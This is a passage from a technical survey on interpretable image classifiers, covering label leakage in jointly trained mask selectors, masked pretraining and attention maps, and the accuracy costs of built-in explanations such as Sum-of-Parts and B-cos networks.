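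Two radiologists then ranked the four models' masks on 50 of the X-rays by whether the visible region was enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The ranking shows that REAL-X's masks contain evidence doctors would use, but not that its predictor used the same evidence.

### REAL-X and its costs

REAL-X applies the idea behind EVAL-X during training. The predictor learns only from random masks r:

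maximise over θ: E[ log p_θ(y | x_r) ]

The selector still trains on the usual trade-off between accuracy and mask size, but with this predictor judging its masks.

The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it can't learn any code they contain. If the selector revealed pixel 3 in the top row, the predictor would receive a black pixel that doesn't improve its prediction.

The drawback is that the predictor has to handle an enormous number of random selections instead of specialising in useful ones. On a synthetic task, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, repeated this task and got 41.9% for REAL-X and 10.2% for INVASE. REAL-X also predicted worst of the five methods they compared on this task, with an AUC of 0.748 against 0.781 for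 the next lowest.

### Evidence that decides where to look

A mask can also mislead by leaving out evidence that the model used. Suppose a network distinguishes ducks from geese by the bill when the bird is on water and by the legs when it is on land. The selector needs the background to choose between the two, but it can then show the predictor only the bill or only the legs. That part is enough for the predictor to apply the right rule, so the mask can omit the background even though it affects every prediction.

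Jethani and colleagues call such evidence a control flow feature. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin value, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, but if the value is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A mask that shows only the scan or only the X-ray leaves out the troponin value, which was the reason for choosing that image.

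The joint objective provably favours masks that omit the control flow feature, which determines the branch of the decision, when each branch uses a different set of features. Showing that feature would add to the penalty without improving the prediction, because the predictor can already infer the branch from the set of features it receives.

In synthetic tests, the sign of one feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. REAL-X selected this feature in every case. Depending on the task, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, INVASE in 38% to 47%, and BASE-X in 25% to 35%.

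EVAL-X can miss such omissions. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), a study of text classifiers, treats a 10% drop under EVAL-X as the sign of a code. On the task where L2X left out the control flow feature most often, L2X was more accurate under EVAL-X (68.4%) than with its own predictor (67.1%).

### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues replaced these separate failures with two general definitions. Write x_S for the visible features and x_H for the hidden ones. A selector has no label leakage if

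p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

and no feature leakage if

p(x_H | x_S) = p(x_H | x_S, the selector chose S)

In the digit example, seeing a black pixel in the top row leaves the probability of a 3 at about 0.1. Knowing that the selector chose pixel 3 raises it to 1, so the choice of pixel leaks the label.

Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate feature leakage with two independent features, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label:

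| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Without a code, computing the sum requires both features. But all four selections look different, so a predictor that knows the code can recover the label and both features from an average of 0.75 visible features.

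A selector has neither kind of leakage exactly when the probability of each mask depends only on the features the mask shows. This condition is very strict. For example, a selector that shows a duck on the left of a photograph would probably have chosen a different mask if there had been a larger duck on the right, so its choice reveals something about the hidden right side. AIM, iFAM and SANM all compute their masks from the whole image, so they almost certainly have some feature leakage. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the leak reveals about the label.

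To check existing methods, Oosterhuis and colleagues built a problem with ten yes-or-no features and computed the best accuracy possible without leakage for each mask size. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tabular data, all exceeded this limit, so all four leak. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten.

REAL-X can fail even though its predictor can't learn a code, because the selector still has access to the hidden features and can use them to choose visible ones that push the predictor towards the right answer. For instance, it could recognise a duck by its bill and then show a patch of lake, because the predictor treats water as strong evidence for "duck".

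### SUWR: choosing without looking ahead

Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a remedy called sequential unmasking without reversion, or SUWR. The selector starts with the whole image hidden. At each step it either stops or reveals another part, and this choice depends only on the parts already revealed. It can't hide a part again. The final mask therefore can't depend on anything that stayed hidden.

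SUWR has to choose its first patch without seeing the image, so the probabilities are the same for every image. If a duck could be anywhere in the photograph, SUWR may need several steps to find it, and the mask includes every patch revealed along the way. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that when all combinations of feature values are possible and the mask may show only one feature, any leak-free choice of that feature must be independent of the image.

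On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing, SUWR was consistently more accurate than REAL-X for the same number of visible pixels or patches. On Fashion-MNIST, where it revealed patches of three by three pixels, it did better with six patches than a method that shows the same ten patches of every image. It recognised one pair of trousers from two patches and a bag from four, one of which was empty. These masks are faithful, even though few people would have chosen the same patches.

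SUWR runs its selector once per step, so large images would take a lot of computation unless each step unmasked a large region. Oosterhuis and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Measuring how much a mask encodes

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding by essentially the same condition as label leakage. An explanation encodes if the selector's choice of values to show gives information about the label beyond what the values themselves give. The paper identifies three kinds of encoding. A position code signals the class by where the mask is, as in the digit example. A prediction-based code shows whatever best suggests the class the selector has already inferred, like the patch of lake. A marginal code leaves out a control flow feature.

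One test uses photographs of cats and dogs. Each image has four patches, with colours on the left and animals on the right. If the top-left patch is blue, the animal at the top right determines the label, and if it is red, the animal at the bottom right does. Suppose the colours and animals are independent and equally common. If the mask shows only a dog at the top right, the label is "dog" with probability 0.75, because the colour might be red and the animal at the bottom right might be a cat. But someone who knows that the selector always shows the deciding animal can infer that the hidden colour is blue, which raises the probability to 1.

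When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to selecting one patch, it selected the deciding animal and left out the colour on every image in the dataset. So REAL-X can encode even when it has only four masks to choose from, and its perfect record on the earlier synthetic tests depended on masks large enough to include the control flow feature.

EVAL-X doesn't catch this reliably. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode, but a limit on mask size can put that explanation out of reach. Among the explanations that remain, one that encodes can outscore one that doesn't. They therefore subtract a penalty:

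STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ

Here φ is the information about the label that the choice of mask adds to the visible values. It is zero only if the explanation does not encode. They set α to 20. On the cats and dogs, where higher scores are better, they found:

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the deciding animal | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom-right animal | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
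| A patch whose position signals the class | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best suggests the class | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The deciding animal without the colour | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |

EVAL-X ranks two of the encoding explanations above the fixed one, but STRIPE-X ranks all three below it. Guessing between two equally common labels scores −0.69, so a STRIPE-X score below that indicates encoding.

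STRIPE-X needs trained models to estimate both of its terms. With α at 20, an error of 0.01 in φ changes the score by 0.2. The deciding animal without the colour has a φ of about 0.02, so a modest error could hide it. φ would also be much harder to estimate for a mask over hundreds of cells than for four patches.

### Sufficient pixels that mean nothing to people

Even without a trained selector, a mask can be sufficient for a classifier but meaningless to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest sets of pixels that keep an ordinary classifier confident. They replaced pixels one at a time with the dataset's average colour, always choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the class probability least. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was still 99% confident when the remaining pixels averaged less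 than 5% of the image, or about 50 scattered pixels in which people could make out no object. The classifiers were slightly more confident on the 5% of pixels this procedure kept than on whole images.

A mask that is sufficient for one network can be nearly useless for another. A ResNet-18 classified images from its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on the same subsets.

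Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels still contain real patterns in the dataset. They trained new classifiers on only such pixels, keeping 5% of each CIFAR-10 image or 10% of each ImageNet image, and accuracy hardly fell on test images reduced in the same way. Label encoding could also explain this result. The search uses the class predicted from the whole image to decide which pixels to keep, so their positions may reveal the class, as mask shapes did for Rong and colleagues' classifier.

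Another approach, used by COMET, tries to select the complete foreground. For the duck, this would mean the whole bird and not just enough of it to identify the class. Such a mask is easier to understand and leaves the selector less freedom in what to include, but it can't show whether the model relied on the bill or the wing.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

The strongest guarantee for jointly trained masks comes from adding an opponent. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea and the names from the theory of interactive proofs. Arthur is the predictor, and two selectors choose which pixels it sees. Merlin tries to make Arthur predict the right class, and Morgana tries to make it predict the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which selector chose the pixels, and it may answer "Don't know!"

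Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and both kinds of photograph contain sea and sky. Merlin could show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur could learn this code. But Morgana could then show the sky in a photograph of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". Arthur does better by answering "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, which forces Merlin to show the boat itself.

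The guarantee concerns precision, which is the chance that another image with the same visible pixels belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be the share of images for which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's pixels, and ε_s the share for which Morgana gets it to name the wrong class, each taken for the worse of the two classes. Then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

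B measures how unequal the class sizes are and is 1 if they are equal. α compares how well Morgana finds misleading pixels with how well Merlin finds the same pixels as honest evidence. If both error rates are 5% and the other quantities are all 1, precision is at least 90%.

The remaining quantity, κ, measures how far a set of features can be concentrated in a few images of one class while being spread across many images of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a class with six images of a single fish, each of a different kind, and one image of six different fruits. The other class has six images of a single fruit and one image of all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so none indicates the class and precision is only 50%. Yet Morgana can exploit the code only in the two images with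 six objects. Here κ is 6, which would lower the guarantee from 90% to 71% at error rates of 5%.

Nobody can currently compute κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assume it is small, and conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit a large κ. They also assume that there are only two classes, that every image clearly belongs to one of them, and that Morgana is about as capable as Merlin. An alternative design, in which the opponent tries to classify the image from the hidden part, has the same difficulty, since in the fish and fruit example that opponent would also fail to expose the code in most images.

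In tests on two pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, the bound never exceeded the measured precision. It was close to the measured precision for large masks but far below it for very small ones.

A test on census data showed how Morgana counters a deliberate code between Merlin and Arthur. The model had to accept only men, while a penalty discouraged Merlin from showing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which feature he saw. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. A larger penalty stopped that, but accuracy fell to 45%, and the model could no longer tell men from women.

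The guarantee doesn't rule out spurious features. If most ducks in the dataset are on water, a patch of water has high precision for "duck", and Merlin can select it without violating the guarantee.

### Coarse masks and untested models

The studies of label encoding and leakage tested selectors on images of digits, small pictures of clothing, chest X-rays, and composites of cats and dogs. None tested AIM, PDiscoFormer, iFAM or SANM, so it is still unknown whether these models' masks encode labels.

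Their masks are coarser or smoother than free choices of single pixels, so they can encode less about the class, but they can still encode a lot. On a 7-by-7 grid, the position of one open cell can't distinguish the 200 bird species of CUB-200, but there are 1,226 masks with at most two open cells, enough for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Requiring the open cells to form a three-by-three block leaves only 25 possible masks. That is too few to give each of the 200 species its own mask, but more than enough for the two classes of Waterbirds. Allowing any solid rectangle raises the number to 784.

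Shape penalties may therefore help by restricting the codes a mask can carry. Removing the penalties lowered iFAM's accuracy on swapped backgrounds, though that could simply reflect worse masks. AIM's target for the active area also removes the incentive to shrink the mask to one or two cells, but 12 open cells out of 49 can still be arranged in billions of ways. AIM may not need a code at all, because the features at an open cell can already contain information from the whole photograph.

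High accuracy on swapped backgrounds doesn't rule out a code either. A selector that recognises the bird can encode its class in the mask just as well against a forest as against a lake. A quick first check would be to train a classifier on the masks alone, without pixels or features. Some success wouldn't indicate a code, since a heron's outline differs from a duck's. If the classifier could also separate species with nearly identical outlines, a code would be the likelier explanation.

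## Random masking in pretraining: does it make a model easier to interpret?

The random masks used in pretraining contain no information about any particular decision, and the network doesn't use them when it classifies images, so any benefit for interpretability has to be indirect. Researchers have looked at whether masking produces attention maps that outline objects and whether it helps a network tolerate missing patches. There is fairly good evidence that it helps with missing patches, but little evidence that it makes a network's attention or features easier to understand.

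### What the network learns to predict

The encoder of a masked autoencoder (MAE) processes only the quarter of the patches that stay visible, and a decoder predicts the pixels of the rest. When He and colleagues also gave the encoder placeholder tokens for the hidden patches, the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe, a single linear layer trained to classify from the encoder's frozen features, fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. They suspect the drop occurred because this encoder trained on inputs full of placeholders and then received complete photographs. Missingness bias comes from the opposite mismatch, in which a model trained on complete images receives masked ones.

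Other methods predict features of the hidden patches instead of pixels. In I-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture, one encoder processes the visible patches, and a predictor uses its output to estimate the features that a second encoder computes for the hidden ones. The second encoder's weights are a moving average of the first's, so the network produces its own targets. DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine masked feature prediction with an objective that compares different views of the same image.

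The masks aren't always scattered patches. I-JEPA hides large blocks at random positions, and *Evolved Hierarchical Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (Feng and Zhang, 2025) uses the network itself to shape the masks. It repeatedly merges the patches that are most similar according to the network's attention, which gives a tree running from single patches to large regions. It hides small branches early in training and larger ones later. These masks depend on the image, but they are meant to keep the task suitably difficult. If a mask covers a duck's head, the network has to infer the head from the rest of the picture. The process uses no labels, so the masks can't show which parts of the image matter for a given label.

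### Attention maps that outline objects

Much of the interest in self-supervised attention maps comes from DINO, which has no masking objective. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, train a student network to match the output of a teacher network. The teacher receives crops that cover most of the image, while the student also receives small ones. If P_t and P_s are the two networks' output distributions, the student minimises

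−Σₖ P_t(k) log P_s(k)

A student model that receives only a duck's wing has to match the output its teacher model produces from most of the photograph. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

To test the attention maps, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together received 60% of the class token's attention in the last layer and compared them with outlines of the objects. A transformer layer computes several attention patterns in parallel, called heads. For the best head of a small transformer, the overlap was 45.9% after DINO training and 27.3% after supervised training.

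Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, ran a similar test on transformers trained in six ways. In all of them, the overlap stopped rising around layers three to six of twelve. In later layers, the supervised network's and CLIP's maps broke up into sparse repeating patterns with no apparent relation to the object. The best heads of MAE and BEiT, which both learn by reconstructing masked images, reached overlaps comparable with DINO's. So masked pretraining can produce object-shaped maps, but it isn't necessary for them. Both studies reported results for the best heads, and identifying those heads requires object outlines that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

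Masked reconstruction may give cleaner maps in one respect. Some large transformers attend strongly to a few uninformative background patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports these artifacts in every last-layer attention head examined in one network, but none in MAE's feature maps. It attributes their absence to MAE's loss, which applies to individual patches and never requires the network to summarise the whole image.

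Even a clean outline of the duck is weak evidence about a classification, because the pretrained network has not yet learned any classes and, by the last layer, its tokens have exchanged information across the whole image.

### MAE's attention is nearly uniform

The lack of a summary helps explain why MAE's features classify poorly without fine-tuning. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, traced part of the problem to the class token. They measured the entropy of its attention over the 196 patches, which is highest, at ln 196 = 5.28, when every patch receives the same amount. Averaged over the layers, the entropy was 5.03 for MAE and 4.70 for DINO, equivalent to an even spread over about 153 and 110 patches. MAE's class token also directs about 40 to 50% of its attention to itself, which is unsurprising because no part of MAE's loss trains that token to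 describe the image. Fine-tuning with class labels lowered the entropy to about the level of DINO and similar methods.

The averages hide differences between heads, so MAE can have nearly uniform attention overall and still contain a head whose attention follows the object.

As a remedy, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues replace the class token with a weighted sum of the patch features. A linear function t gives each patch's feature vector zᵢ a score, and its weight is

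sᵢ = exp(t(zᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(t(zⱼ))

If patches showing a bill, a wing and a lake had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The function and a linear classifier train together on class labels, while the backbone stays frozen. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, weighted | CUB-200, standard | CUB-200, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
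| MAE | 67.8 | 71.6 | 45.8 | 65.9 |
| SimMIM | 51.5 | 62.8 | 17.9 | 61.8 |
| CAPI | 76.2 | 82.4 | 25.9 | 79.7 |

SimMIM predicts pixels and CAPI predicts features. The standard summary of an image is the class token, but CAPI doesn't have one, so the average of its patches is used instead. With the weights, DINO's ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.2%.

This remedy is a small self-masking classifier, in which a selector and a predictor learn together from class labels and the weights act as a soft late mask. The weights locate objects better than the class token's attention. On a test that draws a box around the highlighted area and compares it with the true box, the score rose from 53.3 to 59.4 for MAE and from 44.3 to 65.1 for BEiT-v2.

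MAE's patch features therefore contain the information needed to find the object, but random masking did not train the network to use it. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues also looked for good patch weights without using labels. MAE's most concentrated attention head gave 66.3% accuracy on ImageNet and the central patch's attention gave 65.2%, both worse than the class token. Using DINO's attention maps gave 70.9%. They tested the weights for accuracy and location, but not for faithfulness. A mask applied late, to transformer features, can leak information from the patches it downweights.

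### Tolerance of missing patches

Early masking and sufficiency tests both require a classifier that still works when most of the image is missing. MAE trains its encoder under these conditions, so the encoder should be a good starting point for one.

*Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) compared the features of complete images with those of the same images after removing 10% to 90% of the patches. MAE's features stayed similar, but the features of a supervised network and of MoCo v3, which learns by comparing views, diverged, especially when many patches were missing. Fine-tuning reduced the similarity, though it stayed higher than in networks trained from scratch.

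The advantage also appears in accuracy. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) pretrained networks in several ways, fine-tuned them on 100 ImageNet classes, and then removed image patches either at random or according to a map of the salient regions. With both a small vision transformer and ResNet-50, the networks pretrained with masking withstood both kinds of removal better than the supervised and contrastive ones.

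Part of the tolerance comes from the architecture. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that transformers tolerated having random patches set to zero far better than convolutional networks, which performed poorly once half of the image was missing. How the network is built up during training also matters. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) found that an MAE that started shallow and gained layers during pretraining classified partly masked images more robustly than one with its full depth from the start.

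Classifiers can also learn to tolerate masking later, through fine-tuning on masked images, as ConvNeXt-B did in Aniraj and colleagues' experiments with early masks. Comparing MAE with other backbones inside a self-masking model would show whether masked pretraining has any further benefit after this fine-tuning.

Tolerance to missing patches reduces missingness bias in a sufficiency test, but it can also make the test less informative, because a network that recognises a duck from almost any quarter of the patches has many sufficient masks.

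### The shape of the mask changes the features

I-JEPA's developers found that masking large blocks works much better than masking scattered patches. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, investigated why in 151 pretraining runs on images and video.

Their argument starts from the loss. Write x_C for the visible patches, f for the encoder and t for the target features. With the best possible predictor and a squared-error loss, the remaining error is the average variance of t given f(x_C), and

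E Var[t | f(x_C)] ≥ E Var[t | x_C]

The encoder reaches the lower limit if it keeps all the information in the visible patches that helps predict t. If interpolating between neighbouring patches predicts t well, training doesn't push the encoder to represent the object. This shortcut can reinforce itself because the targets come from a moving average of the same encoder. An encoder that learns only simple features also produces targets that are easy to interpolate.

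A mask blocks the shortcut if it hides whole patterns. A pattern 64 pixels wide disappears completely only inside a hole at least 64 pixels wide and high. A long strip one patch tall can cover as much area as a block without hiding any such pattern. Xie and Alanwar therefore predicted that strips would do as badly as scattered patches. They trained small transformers on 100 ImageNet classes with equal numbers of hidden and visible patches in every case, and measured accuracy with a linear probe:

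| Shape of the hidden region | Predicting features | Predicting pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 40.8% | 55.1% |
| Strips | 40.3% | 52.9% |
| Twelve small blocks | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Four blocks | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| One block | 62.9% | 58.3% |

The mask's shape matters much less when the network predicts pixels, because the encoder can't make pixels easier to predict. It also hardly matters when the target features are fixed. When Xie and Alanwar took the targets from a trained encoder and never updated it, masking random patches reached 67.3% and masking four blocks reached 68.8%.

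The best mask shape varies by method. With 75% of the image hidden, He and colleagues got 73.5% accuracy from MAE using random patches and 63.9% using blocks. Xie and Alanwar's experiments also used only small transformers, mostly with two runs per setting, and their explanation did not hold for audio.

Masks that hid more unrecoverable content generally led to features that let a linear probe predict the class more accurately and the original pixels less accurately. The mask thus affects what the features represent, but a linear probe can't test whether a person can understand them.

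### Can people understand the features?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this question with human participants. They studied six vision transformers, two trained on class labels and four foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. They split each network's internal activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each image patch using a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept. For each of 559 images, they then chose the three features that mattered most to the network's classification.

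Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, along with RISE heat maps of where it responds in them. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. The score depended on the value of that photograph's RISE map where they clicked, with 50 for the map's average value and 100 for its peak. In the other task, they described the feature in words. A model that matches images with text rated how well each description fitted the feature's images, and a language model measured how closely participants' descriptions agreed.

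The analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks again using HSIC, another attribution method.

| Model | Masked objective in pretraining | Click score, RISE | Click score, HSIC | Fit of description | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | No | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| Supervised ViT-B | No | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
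| DINOv2 | Yes, with another objective | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Yes, with another objective | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | No | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | No | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised ones of the same size. All four foundation models are the size of ViT-B and score below it on every measure in the table, but ViT-B is a single supervised network. The smaller ViT-S is only slightly ahead of DINOv3 and CLIP on the RISE click score, and falls behind both under HSIC.

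CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine masking with self-distillation like DINO's. No model in the study learned by masking alone, so the study doesn't test masking by itself. The two foundation models with a masked objective had RISE click scores of 71.0 and 79.6, and the two without one had 71.4 and 79.7, so the results show no sign that masking helped or hurt. The models also differ in their training data and other objectives, which could hide an effect in either direction.

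The best predictor of a model's scores was locality, meaning how much its features respond to small regions rather than large parts of the image. Locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score. This figure may be somewhat inflated, because Colin and colleagues computed locality from RISE maps, which they also showed to participants and used to score the clicks. ImageNet accuracy had no significant correlation with any of the scores, although six models are too few to rule one out.

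If locality makes features easier to understand, MAE might do well on this test. Walmer and colleagues and Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found that MAE's patches attend to more limited parts of the image than DINO's do. But local attention doesn't guarantee local features, and Colin and colleagues did not include MAE.

VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video, scored far higher than DINOv2 on an automatic test of whether the clips that activate a feature resemble each other, but much of its lead probably came from the way it measures similarity. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported scores of about 0.97 for VideoMAE and between 0.32 and 0.37 for DINOv2 when each model's own features determined which clips counted as similar. The gap did not hold up when the paper used CLIP to measure similarity instead.

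## What built-in explanation costs in accuracy

Self-masking classifiers can be about as accurate as ordinary ones, even though they use less of the image. AIM and iFAM roughly match ordinary networks on normal bird photographs, while SANM loses about 2 points on ImageNet. Many researchers expect interpretable models in general to be less accurate. For self-masking classifiers, the loss depends on the kind of data, how strictly the design limits the classifier, and whether the classifier trains under that limit.

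### The disputed trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. She reproduces a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows a smooth trade-off between the two, and points out that the chart is not based on data and has no units on its axes.

Her evidence comes mainly from structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, like a person's age. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on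 a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

Rudin also argues that we can expect accurate interpretable models in many fields, because a finite dataset often allows many models that are almost equally accurate, and a larger set of these is more likely to include an interpretable one. This doesn't prove that one exists for a given task, and she acknowledges that finding one can take a lot of computation and expertise.

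Photographs are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a network has to construct its own features. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage in vision, and claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability there without losing accuracy. Her example is prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Seven years later, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) still described matching black-box accuracy with truly interpretable models as an unresolved problem.

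### Why one score per feature can fall short

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, trace part of the cost to the way interpretable models add up evidence. They study networks of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) h(x_Gᵢ)

where Gᵢ is a group of features, such as image patches, and h computes evidence from that group alone. The weight θᵢ(x) can depend on the whole input. Write αᵢ for the contribution of group i, which is its weight times its evidence. In the strictest version, every group contains a single feature.

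The contributions assigned to feature groups should predict how much the target function drops when features are deleted. The deletion error is the difference between the actual drop and the total contribution of all the groups that the deletion touches. You et al. sum this error over every possible deletion.

Suppose the target is the product x₁x₂, which is 1 if a duck's bill and webbed feet are both visible and 0 otherwise. Both are visible in this photograph.

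| Deleted | Real drop | Predicted by separate scores | Predicted by one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 1 | α₁ | 1 |
| Feet | 1 | α₂ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | α₁ + α₂ | 1 |

Setting both scores to 1 gets the first two rows right but predicts a drop of 2 instead of 1 in the third. Setting both to 0.5 gets the third row right but is off by 0.5 in each of the other two. The total error is at least 1 for any choice of scores, because (1 − α₁) + (1 − α₂) − (1 − α₁ − α₂) = 1. A single group that contains both features has no error.

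You et al. prove that for any polynomial whose terms involve m different groups of features, a model with at most m groups can have zero error. For single features, they compute the smallest possible total error for up to 20 features and conjecture that it grows exponentially. But the total grows because the number of possible deletions doubles with each added feature. If all 20 features have to be present, the average error per deletion is about 0.18, compared with 0.25 for two.

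The result is also weaker evidence about accuracy than You and colleagues suggest. Two scores of 0.5 add up to 1, the correct output for the complete photograph, and are wrong only about the effect of deleting features. But a model with one score per feature does lose accuracy if each contribution depends on that feature alone. If neither the bill nor the feet add anything on their own, such a model must output 0 when both are visible, instead of the correct 1.

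### Adding up several masks

The Sum-of-Parts method uses a trained classifier, which stays frozen. An attention module, the group generator, scores the image's patches in several ways and keeps the top 20% each time, producing up to 20 masks. The classifier processes each masked image separately. A second module, the group selector, gives each mask a weight, often exactly zero, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the classifier's outputs.

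If three masks produce "duck" scores of 4, 2 and 1, with weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the final score is 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2. Unlike AIM's single mask, the explanation therefore shows how much each visible region contributed. Training adjusts only the generator and the selector, using ordinary labels.

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-S (ImageNet images with object outlines), MultiRC (a reading-comprehension test), and CosmoGrid (simulated maps of matter from which a network estimates two properties of the universe).

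| Task | Original network | Sum-of-Parts | Best other interpretable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S, accuracy | 90.3% | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| MultiRC, accuracy | 68.2% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| CosmoGrid, squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |

The method matched or beat all the interpretable methods it was compared with, but scored 17 points lower than the original network on ImageNet-S. Most of the other interpretable methods gave the classifier only the top 20% of features, as ranked by a post-hoc method, whereas this method uses several masks that can together show much more of the image. Accuracy stopped improving at about five masks, so the method could use five passes instead of 20.

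The theorem can't explain the remaining loss, because the method can choose its groups. A more likely cause is that the frozen classifier was never trained on images with 80% of their patches missing.

You and colleagues also checked for label encoding by training a classifier on the masks alone. Its accuracy on ImageNet-S was 0.10%, no better than guessing, compared with 13.4% for masks made from FullGrad maps. The low accuracy is suspicious because the masks overlap the objects' outlines by 63%, and an outline usually gives some information about the class. The test classifier may simply have trained poorly.

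### B-cos networks

Some inherently interpretable networks hide nothing and instead restrict how the network computes its answer. In an ordinary network, each unit multiplies its input x by a set of weights w and adds up the results. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace this with

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

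where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 gives only 0.09. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns they detect.

For a given image, each layer acts as a linear map. Multiplying these maps together gives a single linear map, whose pixel weights serve as the explanation. The table compares the ImageNet accuracy of these networks with that of ordinary networks of the same design.

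| Architecture | Passes through the data | B-cos accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 90 | 75.6% | −2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 600 | 79.5% | −1.4 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 600 | 77.5% | −5.0 |

Böhle and colleagues point out that the longer training procedure was tuned for ordinary ConvNeXt networks, and they expect similar tuning to help B-cos networks. They also found a small trade-off on CIFAR-10, where raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 improved how well the attributions were localized but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

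*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converted pretrained networks into B-cos networks. The converted networks were as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch, were often more accurate, and took much less compute to train. Some of the accuracy gap may therefore come from training rather than the B-cos design.

### BagNets and prototype networks

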